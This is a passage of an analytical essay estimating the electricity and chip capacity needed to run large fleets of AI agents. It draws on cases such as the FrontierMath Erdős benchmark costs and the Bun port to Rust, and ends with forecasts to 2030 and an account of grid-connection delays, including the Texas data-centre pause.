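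At 40 watts, matching one human workday could take from 0.015 to 3 kilowatt-hours. This 200-fold range is wider than the gap between the two methods.

The 2.5 kilowatts is therefore the power needed to replace one person during working hours, under generous assumptions about cost. Multiplying it by a number of agents is valid only if each agent does exactly one person's work.

### A ceiling on energy

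The price also sets an upper limit, with far fewer assumptions. If a provider sells tokens at or above cost, it cannot have spent more on electricity than the customer paid:

$$E_{\max} = \frac{\text{price paid}}{\text{price of electricity}}$$

At six cents per kilowatt-hour, the ceiling is 16.7 kilowatt-hours per dollar, about 14 times the central estimate of 1.2. At four cents, the lowest price in the 2026 model, it rises to 25. To reach the ceiling, the provider would have to spend all its revenue on electricity, leaving nothing for chips, so the true figure must be well below it. The ceiling is useful because we can calculate it without knowing the model, the hardware or the number of users.

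PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) reports that the cheapest tokens on the market sell for less than it costs to serve them. The ceiling still holds as long as the price covers the electricity. If electricity is 12% of the delivery cost, a provider could charge as little as an eighth of that cost and the ceiling would still hold.

The ceiling is most reliable for work billed by the token, or valued at the per-token prices that companies charge outside developers to use a model through an API (the interface that lets software call it). It is less reliable for free services and flat monthly subscriptions, because a heavy user may pay less than the electricity costs.

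### The cost of 68 open problems

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026, is the clearest public case of hard problems with a known price. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open in August. He picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and required that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

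In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked models to prove or disprove conjectures in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that software can check. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could run programs, hand parts of the work to subagents and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access.

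A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models tested solved none. Astra took 15 hours and $218 to disprove a conjecture about infinite graphs, and 16 hours and $247 to prove one about the prime factors of sums.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost $300 or less at Astra's actual prices, which excluded one that cost $405. They estimated the cost of the run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but at Astra's actual prices the attempts add up to about $37,000.

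Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. At 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, that is 264 megawatt-hours, enough to run 25 American homes for a year. A one-gigawatt data centre would use as much in 16 minutes. The upper limit for the same spending is about 3.7 gigawatt-hours, which the data centre would use in less than four hours.

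Almost all of this energy went into attempts that failed. The 14 successful attempts that Epoch AI recorded on the five problems cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the overall cost. Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing.

*Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) recommends charging the energy of failed attempts to the tasks that agents complete. Its experiments used small models on short and medium-length tasks, but the authors point out that failures weigh more on harder tasks, where fewer attempts succeed. For the Erdős problems the difference is very large:

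- The successful attempts used between 56 and 1,700 kilowatt-hours each, at 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar.
- Including the failures, the campaign used about 53,000 kilowatt-hours for each problem solved.

Astra presumably solved the conjectures that were easiest for it, so neither figure is the energy needed to solve a typical open problem. The other 63 could take ten times as much energy, or a million times as much, or Astra might be unable to solve them however much energy it used.

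Some of the energy may also have gone into formalising proofs rather than finding them. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to build up an advanced result that the Lean library lacked.

The working times suggest that 264 megawatt-hours is too high. The successful attempts took 287 hours in total and cost about $16 an hour. At 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, one attempt would draw 19 kilowatts, so a GB300 rack drawing 130 kilowatts could run only seven attempts at a time. In benchmarks, the same kind of rack served thousands of agents. Astra may be a much larger model, and an attempt can include several subagents, but these two factors would have to account for a difference of several hundred times.

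At the lower factor of 0.175, an attempt would draw 2.8 kilowatts and the whole campaign would have used 39 megawatt-hours. That still seems high compared with the benchmarks, but it is more plausible for a large model with several subagents.

If the failed attempts cost as much per hour as the successful ones, the campaign took around 14,000 hours of work. A fleet of one million agents would work that many hours in less than a minute.

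By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI lists no costs for those, so the same calculation isn't possible.

### A software port and a day of AI research

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator used Claude agents to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 agents worked at a time over 11 days. Some wrote code, and at least two others checked each change for mistakes. The agents read 5.9 billion new tokens and 72 billion cached ones, and wrote 690 million. This cost about $165,000 at API prices. At 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, that is 198 megawatt-hours.

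The port had a clear method and a large set of automatic tests, so it was not an open-ended problem, which makes it useful for checking the estimate of tokens per workday. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 750 workdays. By his estimate, the agents used about 105 million tokens per workday, almost nine times the central estimate in the 2026 model and above the top of its range.

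Sumner guessed how long engineers would have taken to do the port by hand, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But even if the work would have taken them twice as long as he guessed, the agents used more than 50 million tokens per engineer workday, most of them cached. Large projects in which agents check each other's work may need far more tokens than an analyst's charts do.

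OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median was near zero in February and about $150 in June.

At 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, the median researcher's agents would use 720 kilowatt-hours a day. A thousand such researchers would need an average of 30 megawatts. At the 90th percentile, one researcher's agents would use 8,400 kilowatt-hours a day, or four fifths of what an American home uses in a year.

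These figures are probably much too high as well. If a tenth of the researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another four tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940. OpenAI reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If both figures count days in the same way, an agent costs at least $300 for eight hours, or about $38 an hour. At 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, each agent would draw 45 kilowatts, about a third of what a GB300 rack draws. The dollar figures also use the API prices that outside customers would pay, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

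Here are the same bills at both factors and at the ceiling, with electricity at six cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Work | Cost at API prices | At 0.175 kWh per dollar | At 1.2 kWh per dollar | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human workday in the 2026 model | $16.80 | 2.9 kWh | 20 kWh | 280 kWh |
| Median OpenAI researcher, one day | $600 | 105 kWh | 720 kWh | 10 MWh |
| 90th-percentile OpenAI researcher, one day | $7,000 | 1.2 MWh | 8.4 MWh | 117 MWh |
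| Bun port | $165,000 | 29 MWh | 198 MWh | 2,750 MWh |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | $220,000 | 39 MWh | 264 MWh | 3,670 MWh |

The lower factor is probably more accurate for the strongest closed models, because their prices include the highest margins. The higher factor is safer for cheap models and for companies that make little profit on the tokens they sell.

### When to count training

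The central estimates exclude the energy used to train the models, which can be far larger than the energy used for any one project. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including overhead, the cluster would draw 40 to 100 megawatts. Three months of training would use about 90 to 220 gigawatt-hours, several hundred times the higher estimate for the whole Erdős campaign.

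Whether to include the energy used for training depends on the question. An operator who wants to know how many agents a site can run should leave out past training, since that electricity has already been used. The operator should still count any training that runs at the same time on the same power supply, because it leaves less power for the agents.

The total energy used to solve a problem should include a share of the model's training energy, in proportion to use. A project that accounts for a thousandth of everything a model ever does should include a thousandth of the model's training energy. If a company trains a model for one problem only, the total should include all of it. The total should also include the experiments that agents run as part of their work, which in AI research can involve training other models. OpenAI's $600 a day covers only inference, so it leaves out any training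 runs that the researchers' agents start.

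## How large a fleet chips and power can support, now and by 2030

The table below shows the power that fleets of four sizes need if the all-in power of one agent is 40 watts, 400 watts or 2.5 kilowatts. The first two values are the low and high estimates from benchmarks. The third is the price-based estimate, which is probably too high but useful as a cautious upper value.

| Agents | At 40 W each | At 400 W each | At 2.5 kW each |
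|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.2 MW | 12 MW | 75 MW |
| 1 million | 40 MW | 400 MW | 2.5 GW |
| 100 million | 4 GW | 40 GW | 250 GW |
| 1 billion | 40 GW | 400 GW | 2,500 GW |

The largest AI data centres each draw about one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in November 2026. Epoch AI had put its power at about 946 megawatts in September. An undated Epoch AI overview instead lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest, at about 1.1 gigawatts.

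Colossus 2 could power 2.4 million agents at 400 watts each if it had the right chips and did nothing else. It could power 24 million at 40 watts each, but only about 380,000 at 2.5 kilowatts. A fleet of one million agents at 2.5 kilowatts each would need almost three such sites. The operator could spread the fleet across them, because an agent needs only the chips that serve it and doesn't have to be near the others.

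Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. A million agents at 400 watts each would use 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.7% of the 2025 total. A hundred million would need almost three quarters of the 2025 average, and a billion nearly four times the IEA's projection for 2030. At 40 watts each, a billion agents would use about three quarters of the growth the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030.

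### Counting from the chips

By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Ten gigawatts could power 4 million agents at 2.5 kilowatts each, 25 million at 400 watts, or 250 million at 40 watts. The 40-watt figure applies only to agents on the newest racks, and GB200 and GB300 chips made up only about 40% of the computing power.

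*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents AI chips could serve by 2027. Epoch AI starts from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because HBM supply currently limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, and then into a number of agents.

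The other inputs are serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of agent work, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models (the most capable available), or billions on efficient open models.

Chip forecasts allow a rough estimate of power, which the summary does not give. The research firm DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 25.95 million high-end AI chips in 2027, 64.5% more than in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*. That implies about 15.8 million in 2026 and 41.7 million over the two years. A GB300 rack accounts for around 130 kilowatts of a site's power, or about 1.8 kilowatts for each of its 72 chips. At that rate, 41.7 million chips would need about 75 gigawatts.

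Several things could move this figure:

- More than half of the chips are custom designs, such as Google's and Amazon's, and many of them probably draw less than a GB300. If they draw half as much, the total falls to about 55 gigawatts.
- NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, will probably draw more. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected 3.3 kilowatts for each Rubin chip, including its share of the data centre's overhead. Applying that to NVIDIA's 9.1 million chips in 2027 would add about 14 gigawatts.
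- Chips shipped in 2025 are part of Epoch AI's count but not of this sum. They would add less than 10 gigawatts or so, since all the chips sold by January 2026 needed only a little more than that.

Most combinations fall between 50 and 100 gigawatts, as does Dean's forecast of 62 gigawatts for all AI data centres in 2027.

Dividing 75 gigawatts by Epoch AI's count of 33 million to 171 million agents gives 2.3 kilowatts per agent for the smaller number and about 440 watts for the larger. Two billion agents on efficient open models would draw 38 watts each. The 40-watt column of the fleet table therefore suits a fleet on efficient open models, while a fleet that needs the strongest closed models belongs between the other two columns. A million agents on the strongest closed models would need 0.44 to 2.3 gigawatts and 0.6% to 3% of the chips that Epoch AI counted.

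Powering all those chips is the larger difficulty. At full load, they would need more electricity than all the world's data centres together used on average in 2025, and the IEA projects that this use will grow by only 53 gigawatts by 2030. Unless supply grows faster than the IEA projects, some of the chips will have to sit unused until power is available, replace older chips or run well below full load. Li and Bye note that data-centre construction and other constraints could delay bringing the hardware online. Epoch AI warns in its data on memory shipments that some chips may never enter service.

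No operator will have all the chips, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. They need much of it for training and experiments. A company with a tenth of the chips used in Epoch AI's count could run 3.3 to 17 million frontier agents if it used them for nothing else.

### Digital workers and the AI 2027 forecast

Two older estimates also start from chips but count different things. In the first, from October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, each doing as much as one person does in a working day. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for users.

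Those chips would draw 320 megawatts at the world average of about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is a continuous 46 watts per digital worker, or 1.1 kilowatt-hours for each human workday of output, compared with 2.9 to 20 kilowatt-hours by the price method. Across the estimate's 90% interval, the power per worker ranges from 800 watts down to one watt.

Epoch AI contrasts its method with an older one, which divides a company's compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, OpenAI's chips would match only around 100,000 workers, or 3.2 kilowatts per worker. The two estimates differ by a factor of 70 for the same hardware, so a forecast of "workers per gigawatt" depends more on how the forecaster defines a worker than on the chips.

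The second estimate is Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean forecast that by the end of that year the leading company would have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents and draw about 10 gigawatts. The company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

The forecast's own table gives lower figures for the last quarter of 2027, with 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second, which is closer to 30 times human speed. Six per cent of 10 gigawatts is 600 megawatts, so each copy would draw 600 watts if there were a million, or a kilowatt if there were 600,000.

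Those copies are much faster than the agents in the benchmarks. At 430 tokens a second, 600,000 copies would write as much text as 8.6 million agents at 30 tokens a second. Dividing the 600 megawatts among those slower agents gives 70 watts each, well within the range for current hardware.

Dean also worked out how far an operator could trade copies for speed. With a thousand of the inference chips that the forecast expects in 2027, and a model with 10 trillion weights, there are two extremes:

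| Setting | Copies | Tokens a second, each | Tokens a second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance of the model per chip, memory full | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| One instance per ten chips, ten copies each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The fast copies run 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many of them, so the chips produce about a fifteenth as many tokens. If the chips drew the same power, each token would take about 15 times as much energy.

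The hardware in this forecast looks fairly ordinary today. Dean's 2027 inference chip, a very large package the size of 60 H100s, has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes a second. A GB300 rack already has 20.7 terabytes of memory and reads 576 terabytes a second. Dean also expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted 15 million. The AI in the forecast remains speculative, since Dean assumed that research by AI systems would fit superintelligence into a model with 2 trillion weights by the end of 2027.

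Dean's shares can also be applied to Epoch AI's newer count. A company that had 15–20% of the world's compute and used 6% of its own compute for research agents would be using about 1% of the world total, enough for 0.3 to 2 million frontier agents. These agents would probably work at ordinary speeds rather than at 50 times human speed. So a single large developer could plausibly run a million agents by the end of 2027 without giving up much of its other work, provided it had enough power for its chips.

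### How fast capacity grows

A fleet can grow because it gets more power or because each megawatt runs more agents:

$$\text{growth in agents} = \text{growth in power} \times \text{growth in agents per megawatt}$$

The best recent measure of the capacity to run agents comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li used an index that Epoch AI created for this purpose to estimate how much capacity all the AI chips sold so far provide. That capacity grew 4.6 times in one year, while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times.

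*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, says that total AI chip capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. Such work depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the computing power.

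Splitting the 4.6 into power and efficiency takes one more figure. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so compute per megawatt rose by a third each year. If that held for the whole world, power grew 2.6 / 1.33, or 1.95 times, and the remaining growth came from agents per megawatt:

$$4.6 \approx 1.95 \times 2.36$$

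By this estimate, more than half of the growth came from better chips and the rest from more electricity. The split is rough, because OpenAI's chips may have improved faster or slower than the average.

It also describes an unusually good year. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 chip can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, but the next-generation VR200 can serve only about 2.2 times as many as a GB300. If a VR200 draws the 3.3 kilowatts that Dean projected, compared with 1.8 for a GB300, agents per megawatt would rise by only 20%.

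NVIDIA claims a far larger gain for Vera Rubin, up to 30 times more work per megawatt. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's index leaves out software and NVIDIA's claim is for the most favourable speed. There was a similar gap for the last generation, when a GB300 chip served 41 times as many agents as an H200 in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, five times the gain on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's model doesn't match real systems exactly either, since a GB300 running the open model Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

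Recent sales are another sign that growth will slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing 3.3 times a year, growth in the total will fall from 4.6 times a year towards 3.3. That is close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the supply of tokens from a fixed model would grow 3.4 times a year in the long run. Epoch AI took that rate from the growth in compute, which was slower than the growth in memory speed, 4.1 times a year.

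### Fleets in 2030

The table below estimates the 2030 fleet by starting from Epoch AI's count for the end of 2027, which is 33 to 171 million frontier agents on 75 gigawatts, and assuming that all those chips have power. It then applies three years of growth in agents per megawatt, at either 1.33 times a year (the rate for compute per megawatt at OpenAI) or 2.36 times a year (the rate estimated for 2025–26).

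| Power for AI in 2030 | Agents per megawatt grow 1.33 times a year | Agents per megawatt grow 2.36 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 63 GW | 65–340 million | 360 million–1.9 billion |
| 150 GW | 160–810 million | 870 million–4.5 billion |
| 600 GW | 630 million–3.2 billion | 3.5–18 billion |

In the first row, AI gets all the growth that the IEA projects for data centres, on top of the 10 gigawatts that AI chips needed at the start of 2026. This total is less than the 2027 chips would need, so the fleet can grow only through efficiency gains. In the second row, power doubles once between 2027 and 2030.

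In the third row, power doubles every year, as the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers did between 2019 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. That row reaches 600 gigawatts, more than the average load on the entire US grid, so it mainly shows that the doubling has to stop. The right-hand column is also optimistic, because Epoch AI expects a smaller gain from the next generation of chips. It seems reasonable to expect a few hundred million frontier agents worldwide in 2030, and a billion is possible if power or efficiency grows quickly. Even in the lowest case, a fleet of one million would take only 1.5% of the total.

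All these figures assume that an agent's model stays the same size, but models could shrink or grow. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, much faster than chips alone could explain, partly because smaller models catch up with larger ones. An operator satisfied with agents as good as those of 2027 might therefore run far more of them in 2030 than the table suggests. An operator who always wants the newest model might run fewer, because newer models can be larger. Kimi K3, for example, has almost three times as many weights as Kimi K2.6, from the same developer.

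### Why cheaper agents may use more electricity in total

If the energy per agent-hour halves while the number of agents stays the same, the fleet uses half as much electricity. But people also use agents more when they are cheaper to run. If they run three times as many agent-hours, total electricity use rises by half.

The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Lee applies the argument to AI memory in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, saying that caching and compression may reduce the memory needed for a task, but wider use could still raise the total.

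The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. Suppose that energy and price per agent-hour both fall by a factor $g$, and that use grows by $g^{\varepsilon}$. Total electricity then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{g^{\varepsilon}}{g} = g^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

When the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, total electricity use rises. If the energy and price per unit of work both halved ($g = 2$), electricity use would fall by 29% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 41% with an elasticity of 1.5.

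Token counts suggest that use is growing strongly. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed had been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while supply had been growing 3.4-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, agents used 14 times as many tokens in August as in February, while human use grew 2.8 times.

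Neither figure measures elasticity, because models also became more capable over the same period, and people would have used them more even at constant prices. Tenfold growth in tokens also doesn't mean tenfold growth in energy, because cached tokens take less energy to process. More than 85% of the agent tokens on OpenRouter came from the cache, and those tokens accounted for nearly all of the agents' growth relative to human use.

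Epoch AI also compared the levels of supply and demand. It estimated demand if all of the roughly 14 million software engineers worldwide who use AI daily used it as intensively as the heaviest known corporate users, Meta and Apple. Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers had a daily allowance of $300, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, total demand would be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

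The GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply about 6 billion tokens a second with inputs of 25,000 tokens. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would overtake supply in about five months under the high estimate of current demand and in just over three years under the low one. Other chips, which made up about 60% of the world's AI computing power, would delay the shortage, while longer inputs would make it come sooner.

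Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) forecasts slower growth: a 24-fold increase in token consumption by 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year if it takes four years. If tokens per megawatt grew at the faster of the two efficiency rates in the table for 2030, they would rise 31-fold in that time, and AI would need about a quarter less power. At the slower rate, they would rise only 3.2-fold, and AI would need 7.6 times as much power. Both estimates assume that the mix of models and cached tokens stays the same.

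The effect is more direct for an operator with a fixed site and a hard problem. Suppose a 400-megawatt site runs a million agents at 400 watts each. If each agent needed only 200 watts, the operator would probably run two million. As long as the operator thinks another agent is worth its cost, efficiency enlarges the fleet and the site keeps drawing 400 megawatts.

### Half of the world's work

In the most ambitious scenario, AI does as much work as half of the global workforce by 2030. The 2026 model that estimated 20 kilowatt-hours for a human workday gives about 11,000 terawatt-hours a year for this scenario, at 15 million tokens per workday. That is roughly a third of the 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity the world uses now. The work includes tasks that nobody does today as well as existing jobs, so the scenario doesn't require software to drive trucks or lay bricks.

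The model compares this with the electricity that new power plants could provide. It assumes that world generation grows by 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, which is less than the largest annual increase so far, about 1,500. Four years of the assumed growth would provide 4,000 terawatt-hours for AI only if AI used all of the added electricity.

According to the analysis that presents the model, agents would have to keep to around 10 million tokens per workday for the scenario to have a chance. But at the model's ratio of energy to tokens, that would take about 7,300 terawatt-hours. Staying within 4,000 terawatt-hours would allow only about 5.5 million tokens per workday, unless each token took less energy.

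Energy per workday is a better test than tokens, because the energy behind a token varies so much. Half of the global workforce is about 2 billion people in this model. At 250 working days a year each, they do 500 billion workdays, so 4,000 terawatt-hours would allow 8 kilowatt-hours for each. The estimates so far fall on both sides of that limit:

| Basis for the estimate | Energy per workday | Electricity per year | Average power |
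|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at 40 watts for eight hours | 0.32 kWh | 160 TWh | 18 GW |
| Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers | 1.1 kWh | 550 TWh | 63 GW |
| Price method, 0.175 kWh per dollar | 2.9 kWh | 1,450 TWh | 166 GW |
| Price method, 1.2 kWh per dollar | 20 kWh | 10,000 TWh | 1,140 GW |
| Bun port, 0.175 kWh per dollar | 38.5 kWh | 19,250 TWh | 2,200 GW |

The figure in the first row is probably far too low, because it assumes that an agent takes as many hours as a person to do the same work. The figures in the next two rows, which are based on short software tasks and analysts' routine work, would fit within four years of growth in electricity generation. If all the work were like the Bun port, it would need 60% of the world's current electricity even at the lower factor. There would be enough energy for this scenario only if most of the work resembled the analysts' tasks, or if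 efficiency improved about fivefold for the rest of the work.

It would also take about 700 million GB300-class chips, the number that the 11,000 terawatt-hours could run all year at 1.8 kilowatts each. That is 27 years of shipments at the rate DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027. At 2.9 kilowatt-hours per workday, it would take 92 million chips, or three and a half years of shipments, if none were used for anything else.

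## How fast new electricity can reach data centres

Connecting a large data centre to an American grid takes three to seven years, while building one takes one to two, according to the Dutch bank Rabobank. An operator could finish a site and fill it with chips years before the grid can supply it. Many AI companies now avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, but they face other delays there, including getting air permits and a shortage of turbines.

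### How a region with spare energy can run short of power

A grid has to meet demand at every moment, so the busiest hour of the year sets its limit. Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts of power plants, and its customers use 6 gigawatts on average and 9.8 on the hottest afternoon. Over a year, the plants could generate 35 terawatt-hours more than customers use, and a 400-megawatt fleet of agents would need only a tenth of that. But on the hottest afternoon, the fleet would raise demand to 10.2 gigawatts, and 0.2 gigawatts of it would go unmet. The region can power the fleet only if it builds more capacity or the fleet's operator agrees to cut use in those hours.

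Real grids have a lot of this idle capacity. In 2024, 42% of capacity on the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) grid, which supplies about 90% of the state's electricity, went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

The electricity also has to reach the site. When a transmission line is full, grid operators have to run expensive plants on one side of it while cheaper ones stand idle on the other. This and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in the United States in 2023. Bye explains in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* that a new line typically takes around ten years, partly because every landowner on the route has to agree. Holdouts among 1,700 landowners have stalled one line between Kansas and Indiana for over a decade.

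At the end of the power line, transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use, and switchgear connects and disconnects the circuits. Without this equipment, a site can't use power even from a plant next door. In the SemiAnalysis article *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that this equipment is becoming as much of a concern as generators, because data centres need the same standard equipment inside their buildings.

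All of these shortages are local. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin attributes the problem more to large sites being built faster than the grid around them than to a worldwide lack of electricity.

### From application to power

American grids all use roughly the same procedure for a new connection:

1. The developer applies and pays a deposit. Many grids also require proof that the developer controls the land.
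2. The grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the new site attached, and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer can accept the cost or withdraw.
3. Engineers design the physical connection, and the developer gets a second quote.
4. The two sides sign an agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades.
5. The grid operator approves the site to start drawing power.

The best statistics are for power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue. Half of the plants that signed agreements in 2023 had waited more than 34 months to reach that step. The median wait for the whole process was 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. The difference between the two 2023 figures suggests that step 4 takes nearly two years, although the two medians cover different plants.

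There is no equally good public record of how long data centres wait for power, but two estimates of the longest waits agree. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* puts them at seven years, and Contrary Research's *Mapping the Shadow Grid* gives the same figure for Northern Virginia, historically the largest data-centre market in the United States.

Speculative requests make the queue slower for everyone. Applying is cheap, so developers ask for power in several places and keep the best offer. Power plants and other projects have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. Each withdrawal can change which upgrades the remaining projects need, and the grid operator may then have to study those projects again. One restudy raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running. Many operators now study projects in groups to reduce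 the effect of each withdrawal.

### The Texas pause

By August 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). Demand on the grid peaked at a record 91 gigawatts on 22 July (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). The amount requested for data centres had roughly tripled in ten months, from 143.5 gigawatts in October 2025 (Works in Progress).

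On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and told regulators to approve no more connections until the audit was complete. The same day, ERCOT responded by postponing Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, and barring data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more from switching on (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). Abbott's order covered data centres of every size, but National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) names two likely exceptions: sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, and sites that generate all their own power.

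Even those sites soon faced a delay, because on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. That second pause ended on 16 November. The first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

The pause on grid connections apparently continues, since neither public records nor news coverage showed any notice lifting it as of 28 November. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that data centres representing 95% of the projects in the audit had answered its questions by early December. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. The outcome may not last long, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes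 office on 19 January, has promised her own moratorium.

Most of the 474 gigawatts will never be built. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it provisionally put 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier of Batch Zero and 127.9 in a second tier, and excluded another 302.2. Even the top tier is large compared with what the grid has supplied to data centres so far. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that Texan data centres will draw 13.5 gigawatts from the grid in 2026, about 3.6 gigawatts (36%) more than in 2025. Connecting the top tier would take almost 19 years if demand kept growing by 3.6 gigawatts a year, or about six if it kept growing by 36% a year.

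### Gas plants on site

Generation on the customer's side of the electricity meter, known as "behind the meter", takes about 6 to 18 months to set up, according to bitsnwatts' *Power Before Chips*, an industry newsletter. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site generation at AI sites, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. But they expect on-site plants to be powering only about 3 gigawatts of computers in the United States by the end of the year, so orders are a poor guide to how much power will arrive soon.

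Large gas turbines are the hardest equipment to get, because utilities want them too. The first open delivery slots are now after 2030. GE Vernova, one of the three biggest makers, has a backlog of about 100 gigawatts, according to Orrerie, an unsigned market report. The company planned to build 20 gigawatts a year by 2026 and 24 by 2028, so clearing the backlog would take four to five years, which fits the 2030 date. Buyers can get turbines sooner by taking over someone else's slot. In one public case, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included.

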